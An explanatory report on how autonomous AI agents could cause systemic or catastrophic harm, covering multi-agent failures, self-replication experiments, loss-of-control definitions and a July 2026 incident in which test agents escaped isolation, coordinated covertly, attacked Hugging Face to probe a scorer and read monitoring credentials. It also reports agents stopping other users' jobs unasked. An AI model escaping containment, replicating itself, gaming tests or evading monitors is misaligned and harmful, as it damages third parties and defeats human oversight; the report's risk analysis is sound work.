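The selling program worked as instructed. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders followed the same trading pattern as on the previous three days. The firms that worked as intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Testing each program on its own would probably not have revealed the danger, and the same could be true of AI agents.

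The remedy is harder to apply to AI agents. All E-mini trading ran through one exchange, which could pause it and had a rule for when to do so. AI agents act through email, bank accounts and many companies' software, and nobody could pause them all from one place. The exchanges could also cancel bad trades, but some harms AI agents might cause, such as a missed operation at a hospital, can't be reversed.

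### When agents work in groups

Groups of agents can do harm even if each does its own job reasonably well. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of agents that manage energy supplies and draw water from the same reservoir. Each takes what its owner needs, and together they empty the reservoir. People have long managed shared resources by monitoring use, enforcing quotas and penalizing those who take too much, but somebody has to set up these controls for agents too.

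Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, measured how well agents share a scarce resource when each serves a different person. They built 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers with a common computing budget, programmers who want their changes in the next software release, urgent patients at a fully booked clinic, and groups who place a single order or booking. In each scenario they compared one agent that served everybody, the coordinator, with a team of separate agents that could send each other messages. The separate agents did worse in every setting. The results for one model, Claude Opus 5, were typical:

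| Setting | Measure | Coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value achieved, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | Value achieved, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the group orders, the coordinator honored one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

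The reasons varied. With the computing budget, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking. In the group orders, somebody almost always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent paid before the request arrived.

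Most of these problems had a fix. With better instructions, the clinic teams reached 95% and overtook the coordinator. When the researchers reran failed group orders with payment blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% for a plain rerun. But each setting needed a different fix, and only someone in charge of the setting could install it. Putting one coordinator in charge of everything would avoid the conflicts but create a common cause, since a single fault would affect every user.

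Agents with a shared goal can have trouble too. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) asked either one agent or a team of nine (a manager and eight programmers) to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Nobody could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

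The teams generally chose less safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. With two older models, the gaps were 1 and 5 points. But capability did not explain the pattern, because on a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

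Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a crowd to assume somebody else will help. Team members tested the finished software less often, and when they saw it would miss patients, they were less likely to fix it. Once the researchers controlled for these behaviors, the average gap fell from 24 points to 4. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help, but appointing one agent as safety lead and having the manager write down the safety requirements usually did.

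Both studies are small compared with a society, and no real patient was at risk. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and measured safety against a single agent's choices, which do not necessarily strike the right balance. Still, both studies found that a group of agents can do worse than one agent running on the same model. Companies that replace one agent with many cannot assume that the group will be as safe.

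### Slow catastrophe

The flash crash lasted minutes and the CrowdStrike outage lasted days, but some researchers think systemic harm from AI could build up over decades and end in an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two hypotheses in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

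Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has destroyed trust in the news, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then a cyberattack, which a healthier society might have survived, cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments, each struggling with crises at home, cannot organize a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

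In the decisive hypothesis, a single superintelligence could reach every part of society, whereas in the accumulative one, ordinary AI systems each disturb one part and the disturbances reinforce each other. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends that governments use central control of the most advanced AI to guard against a decisive catastrophe. For an accumulative one, she recommends a network of regulators who watch different sectors and share what they find.

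Civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity, which is a reason to doubt that recovery would be impossible. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a crisis can now reach every country at once, but the world recovered from it, so it is much weaker evidence that recovery would be impossible.

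Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow catastrophe that needs no final shock. Their argument has six steps:

1. The economy, culture and the state now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems on course deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human labor and thought.
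3. If AI replaces that labor and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so that a company can turn economic power into political influence, and political influence into more economic power.
6. If all of them drift away from what people want, humanity could permanently lose the ability to direct its future, and people might even struggle to meet basic needs.

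The second step is the most original. About 60% of US national income has gone to labor for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. Even brutal governments have needed soldiers, farmers and taxpayers, which gave their subjects some influence. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would need its citizens much less.

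In this argument, companies adopt AI because competitors that do so are cheaper and faster. No AI system has to seek power or disobey anyone. The argument assumes that AI will become better than people at nearly all mental work, since otherwise people would move to other jobs, as they did after earlier inventions. The claim that the outcome would be permanent is also open to doubt, because people might notice what was happening and stop it.

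### Would institutions correct course?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes both accounts for including feedback that makes matters worse but leaving out feedback that improves them, as when a harm angers people and they organize against it. Societies have rarely accepted major changes without a struggle. Jedlička borrows an image from a history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

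The two accidents lend this some support. The exchange had already installed a safeguard against runaway selling, and CrowdStrike changed its release procedure within weeks. In both cases, though, the damage was sudden and obvious, and investigators could trace it to a cause. A slow loss of influence might be neither obvious nor traceable. Kulveit and colleagues describe a case where people grow richer while they lose their say over the economy, so the usual statistics would look excellent.

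Kulveit and colleagues also reply directly that the means of correction would weaken along with everything else. Workers can't threaten to strike if AI can do their jobs. Voters could pass laws to protect human work, but companies that profit from replacing people would have the money and the motive to change voters' minds. A firm that held back on principle would lose business to one that didn't. The criticism is also slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose accumulative hypothesis allows for partial recoveries and holds only that society becomes more fragile overall.

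The reply shows that correction could become harder, but not that it must fail. People have the best chance of correcting the problem when its first effects appear, because they still have their jobs and votes, but the evidence is also weakest then. Much depends on whether they recognize the problem before they lose the power to act on it. Labor's share of national income would be a better warning sign than economic growth, because it would fall even while the economy boomed.

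Resistance could also be dangerous. Jedlička expects serious social conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems exist. He thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could disrupt a society, much as a sound bank can fail when enough depositors believe it will and withdraw their money.

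## How much autonomous AI it would take to cause a catastrophe

One selling program helped set off the flash crash, and one faulty file caused the CrowdStrike outage. The damage didn't depend on how many programs were running in either case. Similarly, the number of agents is only one factor in how dangerous autonomous AI is, and often not the most important one.

### Six measures of scale

The number of copies determines how much work agents can do at the same time. Computing power limits both that number and how much calculation each copy can put into a step. Speed matters relative to the people who would have to respond, because an agent that does its damage in a minute leaves them no time. Access means what the agents' credentials allow them to change, and duration is how long they run before somebody stops them. Society's dependence is the number of people who would be harmed if the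 system failed or someone had to switch it off.

Four invented cases show how differently these measures can combine.

| Agents | Copies | What they can change | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize public documents | 100,000 | Nothing | Wasted computing power |
| Run scams from ordinary email accounts | 10,000 | Whatever the victims hand over | Large, but it builds up day by day |
| Handle a city's building permits for ten years | 50 | Permit records | Slow, and hard to reverse |
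| Installs updates on every hospital computer in a country | 1 | All the machines at once | Deaths within hours |

The single agent in the last row could do more harm than the other 110,050 together. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how AI could lead to a permanent catastrophe, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue that a small disruption in a critical service can matter more than a larger failure somewhere isolated. They consider the number of copies an inadequate measure of what a group of agents can do, because useful work also requires local information, tools and permissions, and the copies may coordinate badly or share the same weakness.

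The number of agents does matter for work that divides easily, such as running scams or searching software for flaws. More agents can also have a better chance of gaining access to a system. If 10,000 agents are looking for a password to a hospital's system, only one has to find it. Access can grow without new agents, too. A RAND paper on robotics warns that a single software update could put millions of robots in the service of an AI-enabled adversary.

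### Where California and OpenAI draw the line

Lawmakers and companies have had to decide how much harm counts as a catastrophe. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which covers developers of the most advanced models, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for deciding which model abilities need special safeguards, sets a much higher bar. It counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set the bar high so that the worst risks get the most attention, and its safeguards also cover many smaller harms. The company was preparing a new version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’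 Cyber Threshold* (2026), but it still used the existing framework to assess its Astra model in September.

How much AI it would take to reach these thresholds depends mostly on what the AI has access to. If the 10,000 scam agents each took $500 a day, they would take $150 million in a month, $1 billion in 200 days and $100 billion in about 55 years. The police and the banks would have plenty of time to respond. CrowdStrike's single faulty file cost large American companies an estimated $5.4 billion. That is above California's $1 billion threshold, if lost business counts as damage, and far below OpenAI's.

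A court might treat the scams as thousands of separate incidents, each causing far less than $1 billion in damage. Neither threshold depends on whether people can recover, so damage that a country repairs in a year counts the same as damage it never repairs. Both also exclude the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which could happen without any deaths and may even accompany rising incomes.

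OpenAI's framework also requires a danger to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a capability must meet all five criteria to count. A danger that nobody yet knows how to measure therefore does not qualify, and a slow harm can qualify only if it is irreversible, which is hard to establish while the harm is still small.

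Neither line limits the amount of AI. OpenAI bases its safeguards on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra can, without human direction, find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems. That description applies however many copies are running.

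### How many agents a set of chips can run

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how many agents someone could run:

number of agents = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per agent

Suppose, for illustration, that a chip produces 1,000 tokens per second and each agent uses 50 tokens per second. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of renting two H100s, a common type of AI chip, at $5 to $8 an hour.

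| Chips | Agents at 50 tokens per second | Agents at 200 tokens per second | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,200 | 300 | $150–240 |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 50,000 | $25,000–40,000 |

On these assumptions, an agent costs 13 to 20 cents an hour at the slower speed. The two middle columns show that the same chips can run many slow agents or fewer fast ones.

The result could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A large model produces fewer tokens per chip than a small one. If each chip produced only 100 tokens per second, 60 chips would run only 120 agents. The chips could also run more agents than estimated, because agents spend part of their time waiting for a web page to load or a program to finish, and other agents can use the chips in the meantime.

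A system can run on far fewer than 60 chips. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight Chinese model, on two H100s, and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B on a single older chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. On a much larger scale, OpenAI recently ran about 10,000 agents at once on a famous mathematical problem. By the formula, that many agents would need 500 chips, which many companies could afford to rent.

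### How one escaped system might become many

A small system outside anyone's control might not stay small. In 2024 METR described this danger as rogue replication, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. The argument has five premises:

1. An agent obtains weights that it can run outside its developer's control.
2. It earns or steals enough computing power to run them.
3. The copies persist, even though people try to find and stop them.
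4. They expand, because they add new copies faster than they lose old ones.
5. The larger population does serious harm that a single copy could not do.

The first premise is already true of open-weight models. With a hosted model, an agent would have to steal the weights. Crawley and Tanaka (2026) point out in *Ecology of AI Agents* that an agent could instead steal the keys to other customers' accounts and run more copies through those. This is easier, but the copies would still run on the developer's hardware, and the developer could cut them off.

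On the second premise, a single older chip costs roughly $700 to $1,400 a month, which an agent that could do paid work online might earn. Criminals have also long broken into other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and Crawley and Tanaka suggest that agents could use the same kind of access to run copies of themselves.

The third premise depends on how well defenders look for copies. According to Air and colleagues, copying a model leaves traces, such as a transfer of about 119 gigabytes and unusual activity on the chips. But AI companies move large models around every day, so the traces look like routine work. The fourth and fifth premises are the hardest to support. Making one copy is much easier than building a population that keeps growing while people hunt for it, and a large population without access to anything important might do little harm.

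Something also has to start the process, so Air and colleagues separate the ability to replicate from the tendency to try. They report that the UK's AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. But in a 2025 experiment, over half of the models tested tried to replicate when the researchers gave them access to a cluster of machines and put them under operational pressure. A person could also deliberately release a model that can replicate, in which case the model's own tendencies would hardly matter.

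### What the self-replication tests found

The results of two 2025 studies on self-replication seemed to conflict. Pan and colleagues gave a Qwen model direct access to a second machine, and it set up a working copy of itself there in 70% of attempts. Black and colleagues tested the separate skills that replication requires, such as obtaining resources and copying weights, but never asked a model to combine them. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of 20 kinds of task.

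*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, rates the first study as weak evidence that models can replicate autonomously and the second as weak evidence that they cannot. Neither study showed a model replicating for long against realistic obstacles, such as needing to acquire resources and avoid detection.

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research went further by requiring agents to break into a second machine before installing a model on it. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. Success rates rose quickly between model generations, from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released nine months later. GPT-5 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of runs. Among the open-weight models, the small Qwen3.6-27B also succeeded in 33% of runs and the larger Qwen3.5-122B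 in 19%. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task, as GPT-5.4 did more than half the time.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself, including its own weights. By that definition, only the Qwen models self-replicated in the experiment. Claude and GPT have no access to their weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen instead. An escaped Claude that spread this way would leave behind copies of Qwen, which are less capable than Claude, but somebody would still have to find and stop them.

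In another trial, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States. That copy moved on to Finland, and the next one to India. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then ended the trial.

When copies of the larger Qwen model attacked new targets, 9% of runs succeeded at the second step of the chain and 6% at the third. At the 6% rate, a copy needs about 17 attempts to produce one new copy. If each attempt takes an hour, the copy has to survive for about 17 hours to replace itself. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder. A copy that lasted that long could make 240 attempts and produce about 14 others, so the chain would keep growing.

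This calculation assumes an endless supply of targets as weak as those in the laboratory. Each laboratory target had a planted flaw and no other defenses, and the researchers told the agent which machine to attack. Outside the laboratory, the agent would have to find servers that it can reach, that have a flaw it can exploit and that contain suitable chips. Few servers on the internet meet all three conditions, and Air and colleagues think this is probably the main obstacle.

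The weakness of the targets is less reassuring than it was in May, because Astra can break into many well-protected systems. The shortage of suitable chips is still a limitation, although models that fit on one chip keep improving. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have given replication a smaller role in their safety rules. Anthropic no longer lists it as a trigger for stronger safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so replication no longer affects whether the company releases a model.

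### Could a population have a critical size?

Crawley and Tanaka express the fourth premise mathematically, borrowing from ecology. In some species, animals depend on one another's help, so the population grows if it is above a certain size and dies out if it is below it. Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) also draw on ecology in *The Ecology of AI Risk* to derive three indicators of risk from AI.

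Suppose first that every agent works alone. In each round it tries to obtain resources for new copies and succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ copies on average, and each round the population loses a share μ of its members, because people shut them down or their money runs out. The population then grows if

κq > μ

Under this condition, whether a population of agents grows or shrinks does not depend on its size. If a population of ten agents would shrink, so would one of ten thousand, and only a more capable model or weaker defenses can make it grow instead.

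Now suppose the agents work together on one attempt per round and share what they find, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they exchanged security flaws on a message board. The chance of success, p(N), then rises with the number of agents N, and the population grows once p(N) is greater than μ/κ. Crawley and Tanaka assume that p(N) follows

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)<sup>−β</sup>

Here p₀ is the success rate of a tested group of N₀ agents, and β measures how much agents gain from working together. In the paper's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents that succeed 10% of the time, but a group needs a 20% success rate to grow, so the tested group would die out. With β at 0.035, however, a group of more than about 463 agents would grow, even though each agent is as capable as before.

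The critical size of 463 is an illustration and is very sensitive to the assumptions. It falls to about 86 if β is twice as large and rises to about 13,400 if β is half as large. If a success doubles the population, increasing the share of agents that defenders remove per round from 20% to 30% also raises the critical size, from 463 to about 21,000.

Two other assumptions in the model favor growth. The first is that a success by 1,000 agents adds ten times as many copies as a success by 100, which requires unlimited computing power. The second is that the share of agents lost stays the same as the population grows, although a large population would probably be easier to notice. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge both points and do not claim that any real population is near a threshold.

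Crawley and Tanaka recommend that developers increase the number of agents in steps, in a controlled environment, and measure how the agents' abilities change before they deploy a larger group. This advice holds even if their formula is wrong, because OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once but has published results on cybersecurity tasks only for groups of up to 16.

### What extinction would require

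Growth, 50 deaths and even a few thousand deaths are all still a long way from extinction. In a 2025 study, researchers at RAND, an American research organization, asked what it would take for AI to kill every human. Lead author Michael Vermeer describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. Then they looked for a counterexample in three areas.

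Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. Disease is a more plausible cause of extinction, but a germ that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave over 800,000 people, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. A combination of germs might come closer to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that cut themselves off. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, such as the poles. Much stronger greenhouse gases might leave none, but an AI would have to arrange their production on an industrial scale without international monitors noticing.

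From these cases the team drew four requirements. The AI would need to:

- have the objective of causing extinction;
- control the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- persuade people to help, and hide its actions for long enough;
- keep operating without people, since it would have to finish the job after society collapsed.

The team thinks an AI that lacked any one of these would fail. Vermeer thinks somebody could still build one with all four, perhaps by accident. He opposes shutting down AI development because people care a lot about its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain.

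None of the listed requirements is a number of copies. The second is about access, and the last is partly about duration. Even a million agents could not meet the last requirement if they depended on human engineers to keep the power on.

The study could examine only methods that people already know about, and a much more capable AI might find others. This objection is fair, but it weakens the three scenarios more than the requirements. Any method would have to reach people on remote islands and in polar stations, so the AI would probably still need to control physical systems and continue without human help. The first requirement, the objective, is more open to question, because a person or group could supply it, or an AI could pursue some other goal whose side effects were fatal. Vermeer replies that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, since each would be immensely difficult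 to carry out.

### Is there a threshold at all?

RAND's requirements set a threshold below which AI agents cannot cause extinction, however many there are. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that catastrophe in general has no fixed list of conditions. They examine five properties of an autonomous system (capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic skill), along with the weakness of the safeguards around it, and find cases where one of the five is unnecessary. For example, a system with little autonomy can help a malicious person, and a single action can do lasting damage even if the system stops a second later. They therefore do not multiply the factors together, because a zero for any one of them would make the total risk zero.

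Instead, they suggest that risk may rise steeply when several factors combine, without any exact point at which it becomes catastrophic. One of their formulas puts the factors through an S-shaped curve. Take only two factors, access and the weakness of safeguards, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and choose some invented weights:

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−u</sup>), where u = −5 + 2 × access + 2 × weakness + 4 × access × weakness

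The score is below 0.01 when both factors are 0, about 0.05 when one is 1 and the other is 0, and 0.95 when both are 1. Someone who tested wide access with strong safeguards, and then weak safeguards with no access, would get two low scores and might miss the danger of combining wide access with weak safeguards. Sienicki and Sienicki say that no data support the formula and that its scores are not probabilities. They think no test result available today can show that a system has crossed an existential threshold.

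The two sides disagree partly because they have different outcomes in mind. The RAND team counted only the death of every human being. Sienicki and Sienicki also include a collapse from which civilization never recovers and a permanent loss of human influence. That loss of influence could happen gradually, with no weapon and no plan to hurt anyone, so RAND's four requirements would not apply to it.

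The two are closer on extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that a worldwide disaster is not enough for extinction, and that anyone who predicts it has to explain why every surviving group would fail to adapt. Crawley and Tanaka's threshold does not settle the question, because it marks the point at which copies begin to multiply. A population could pass that point and do little harm, and the single agent that updates the hospital computers could kill people without copying itself.

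Researchers still disagree about whether the AI must intend harm. The RAND team requires an AI that aims at extinction, whereas Sienicki and Sienicki hold that badly specified goals or reckless deployment could be enough for a catastrophe. On the RAND team's view, evidence that an AI system had formed such an aim would be an important warning sign. But a catastrophe could begin without any hostile aim to detect if Sienicki and Sienicki are right.

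## What it means to keep or lose human control

People can prevent a catastrophe by stopping an AI system early enough, whether or not the system has a hostile aim. They have control over a system if they can notice what it is doing, decide how to respond, and act before the harm becomes irreversible. For example, an office has control over its bookkeeping agent if someone can spot the wrong entries, decide to cancel the agent's credential, and cancel it while the ledger can still be repaired.

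*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes these abilities as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention that repeats until people reach their goal. Each part can fail separately. Information may arrive late or with too little detail, managers may hesitate, and people may take the right action at the wrong time.

Chin and colleagues define control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. For example, a farmer who has a great harvest but can't cook still goes hungry. By this definition, people could lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance if AI disrupted the food supply. They could also keep control of what they care about without directly controlling the AI. The broad definition suits the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but the narrower one is more useful for a single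 incident because investigators can check it by timing events.

### Oversight, alignment and authority

Oversight means watching a system and reviewing what it does. A night guard who sees a fire on a screen but has no phone has oversight without control.

An aligned system pursues what people want it to pursue. An agent might keep a perfect ledger even though nobody could cancel its credential. It would be aligned but not under control, and if its behavior changed, the office could do nothing about it. People can also control a badly aligned system, as long as they catch it every time it misbehaves. This is exhausting in practice, and Chin and colleagues list sufficient alignment as a condition for control.

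Formal authority is the right to give an order, but it doesn't ensure that the order can be carried out. A minister may have the legal power to shut down a model and still be unable to find all its copies. Even when an engineer can stop a test with one command, they may leave it running because nobody has made clear who should decide.

### Definitions of loss of control

Governments and researchers disagree about whether it counts as losing control if people can regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible." The previous year's edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control."

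The EU's Code of Practice covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model," as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses "loss of control" for situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. A bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal goes further and includes any AI system that operates beyond its intended scope.

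| Definition | What people lose | Condition on regaining control |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Control by anyone | No clear path to it |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Control by anyone | Extremely costly or impossible |
| EU Code of Practice | The ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | None |
| RAND | Oversight that adequately constrains the AI | None, but the results could be catastrophic |
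| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Obedience to instructions, rules or intended scope | None |

Suppose a company can't stop an AI agent for a day, then stops it by cutting the power to its servers. This is a loss of control under the EU definition, and also under RAND's if the agent could have caused a catastrophe. It is not one under the 2026 Safety Report's definition, because the company regained control easily.

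*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* favors the strict wording because that wording reserves emergency measures for the worst cases. But nobody knows in the first hours of an incident whether recovery will be possible. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds in companies' safety frameworks for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

### Three degrees

Another approach is to treat loss of control as a matter of degree. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, place scenarios on two axes. Severity is the number of people an event affects and how badly it affects them. Persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm. From 12 scenarios in the literature, they derive three degrees:

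- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

A deviation becomes a bounded loss of control when its economic damage reaches roughly the threshold the US government uses to identify national-level events. Only a strict loss of control requires that people can never regain it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a similar scale from the Institute for Security and Technology, with warning levels from 0 to 5.

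The three degrees work best when severity and persistence rise together, but either can be high without the other. A weak model that keeps copying itself between neglected servers could be very persistent and do little harm. A faulty update to hospital computers could kill hundreds of people in an hour and then do no further harm. Stix and colleagues stress that their boundaries are not exact, and they leave out the gradual loss of human influence because it is too uncertain to place on the axes.

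### The intervention-time test

The degrees describe how an incident turned out. To judge whether people have control while a system is still running, one can compare two lengths of time, both measured from the start of the harmful activity:

time to detect + time to decide + time to carry out the stop < time until the harm becomes irreversible

The left side is the intervention time. People have control only if it is the shorter of the two.

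Suppose an agent is deleting a hospital's records and will reach the last backup in six hours. Staff need four hours to notice, one to decide and half an hour to cut the agent off, so they stop it with half an hour to spare. If a newer agent does the same damage in three hours, the hospital has lost control, although its staff are as quick as before. A faster off switch would not help, because detection alone takes longer than three hours.

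People have a different amount of time to stop each kind of harm, so they can have control over one and not another. In the flash crash, the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading about 13 minutes after the large sale began. That was soon enough for prices to recover, but too late for investors whose bad trades the exchanges did not cancel. To keep control, people must also stop the system completely, because it can still cause harm if one copy keeps running or the means of restarting it remain.

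### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had tested them without some of the safeguards that its public products have, and relied on an isolated environment to keep the agents off the internet.

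OpenAI's technical report names two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that the company never meant to release. Both tended to keep trying when a task was impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but the agents found a way to leave messages in a shared internal service. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an outside inquiry whose scope OpenAI helped to set. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model.

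Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about an automated scorer. Both companies had at first believed that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test, but the agents had already worked out how to produce them. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had got the answers. OpenAI was not using any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

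OpenAI had at least three earlier warnings:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report mentions none |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
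| July 5 | After heavy agent traffic crashed the shared service, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on July 7 |

Staff who investigated the June alert knew about the message board. But on July 5, the leaders responsible for incident response, who could have acted on this information, did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant.

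On July 8, agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board. Two days later, one of them found and shared Hugging Face users' credentials that someone had exposed online. At 4:38 a.m. UTC on July 11, agents obtained internal information from a Hugging Face server. By 4:07 p.m. UTC, they were running their own commands there. In less than 13 hours, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

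### What ended the attack

At about 1:30 a.m. on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they think an external process probably killed the agents, since the agents had not been discussing a common time limit. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were attacking another company, so the stoppage was luck rather than control.

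Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring connected a series of unusual signals and flagged the break-in, and the company locked out the remaining agents on July 13. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but the company did not know whose system it was. Staff had first tried to analyze the logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because the logs contained attack commands. They then used an open-weight Chinese model and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. The agents had spread through the company's systems over a weekend, and it has since changed its alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day.

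OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. At 12:03 p.m. on July 19, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity, this time from agents that were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. Staff began to stop the tests at 5:37 p.m., more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. On July 20, the two companies compared the stolen credentials and realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced the incident the next day.

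Stopping everything took even longer. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on July 29 it found and shut down one more version. The earlier cleanup had also missed material that agents left behind during the attack. One of the July 19 break-ins used this material, which was found by a model that had not taken part in the attack.

### Did anyone have control?

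Hugging Face could no longer keep all its private data secret once agents had copied the first private file. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and accessed five datasets connected with cybersecurity tests. Nobody can undo that, though Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download, so it kept control over what could have been a much larger harm.

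If the agents had wanted to destroy data or plant harmful code, Hugging Face and OpenAI would probably have been too late to stop them. The agents had wide administrator access within 13 hours of running their first command on a Hugging Face server. Hugging Face recorded the last hostile action 46 hours after that command, and OpenAI began to stop its tests after eight days.
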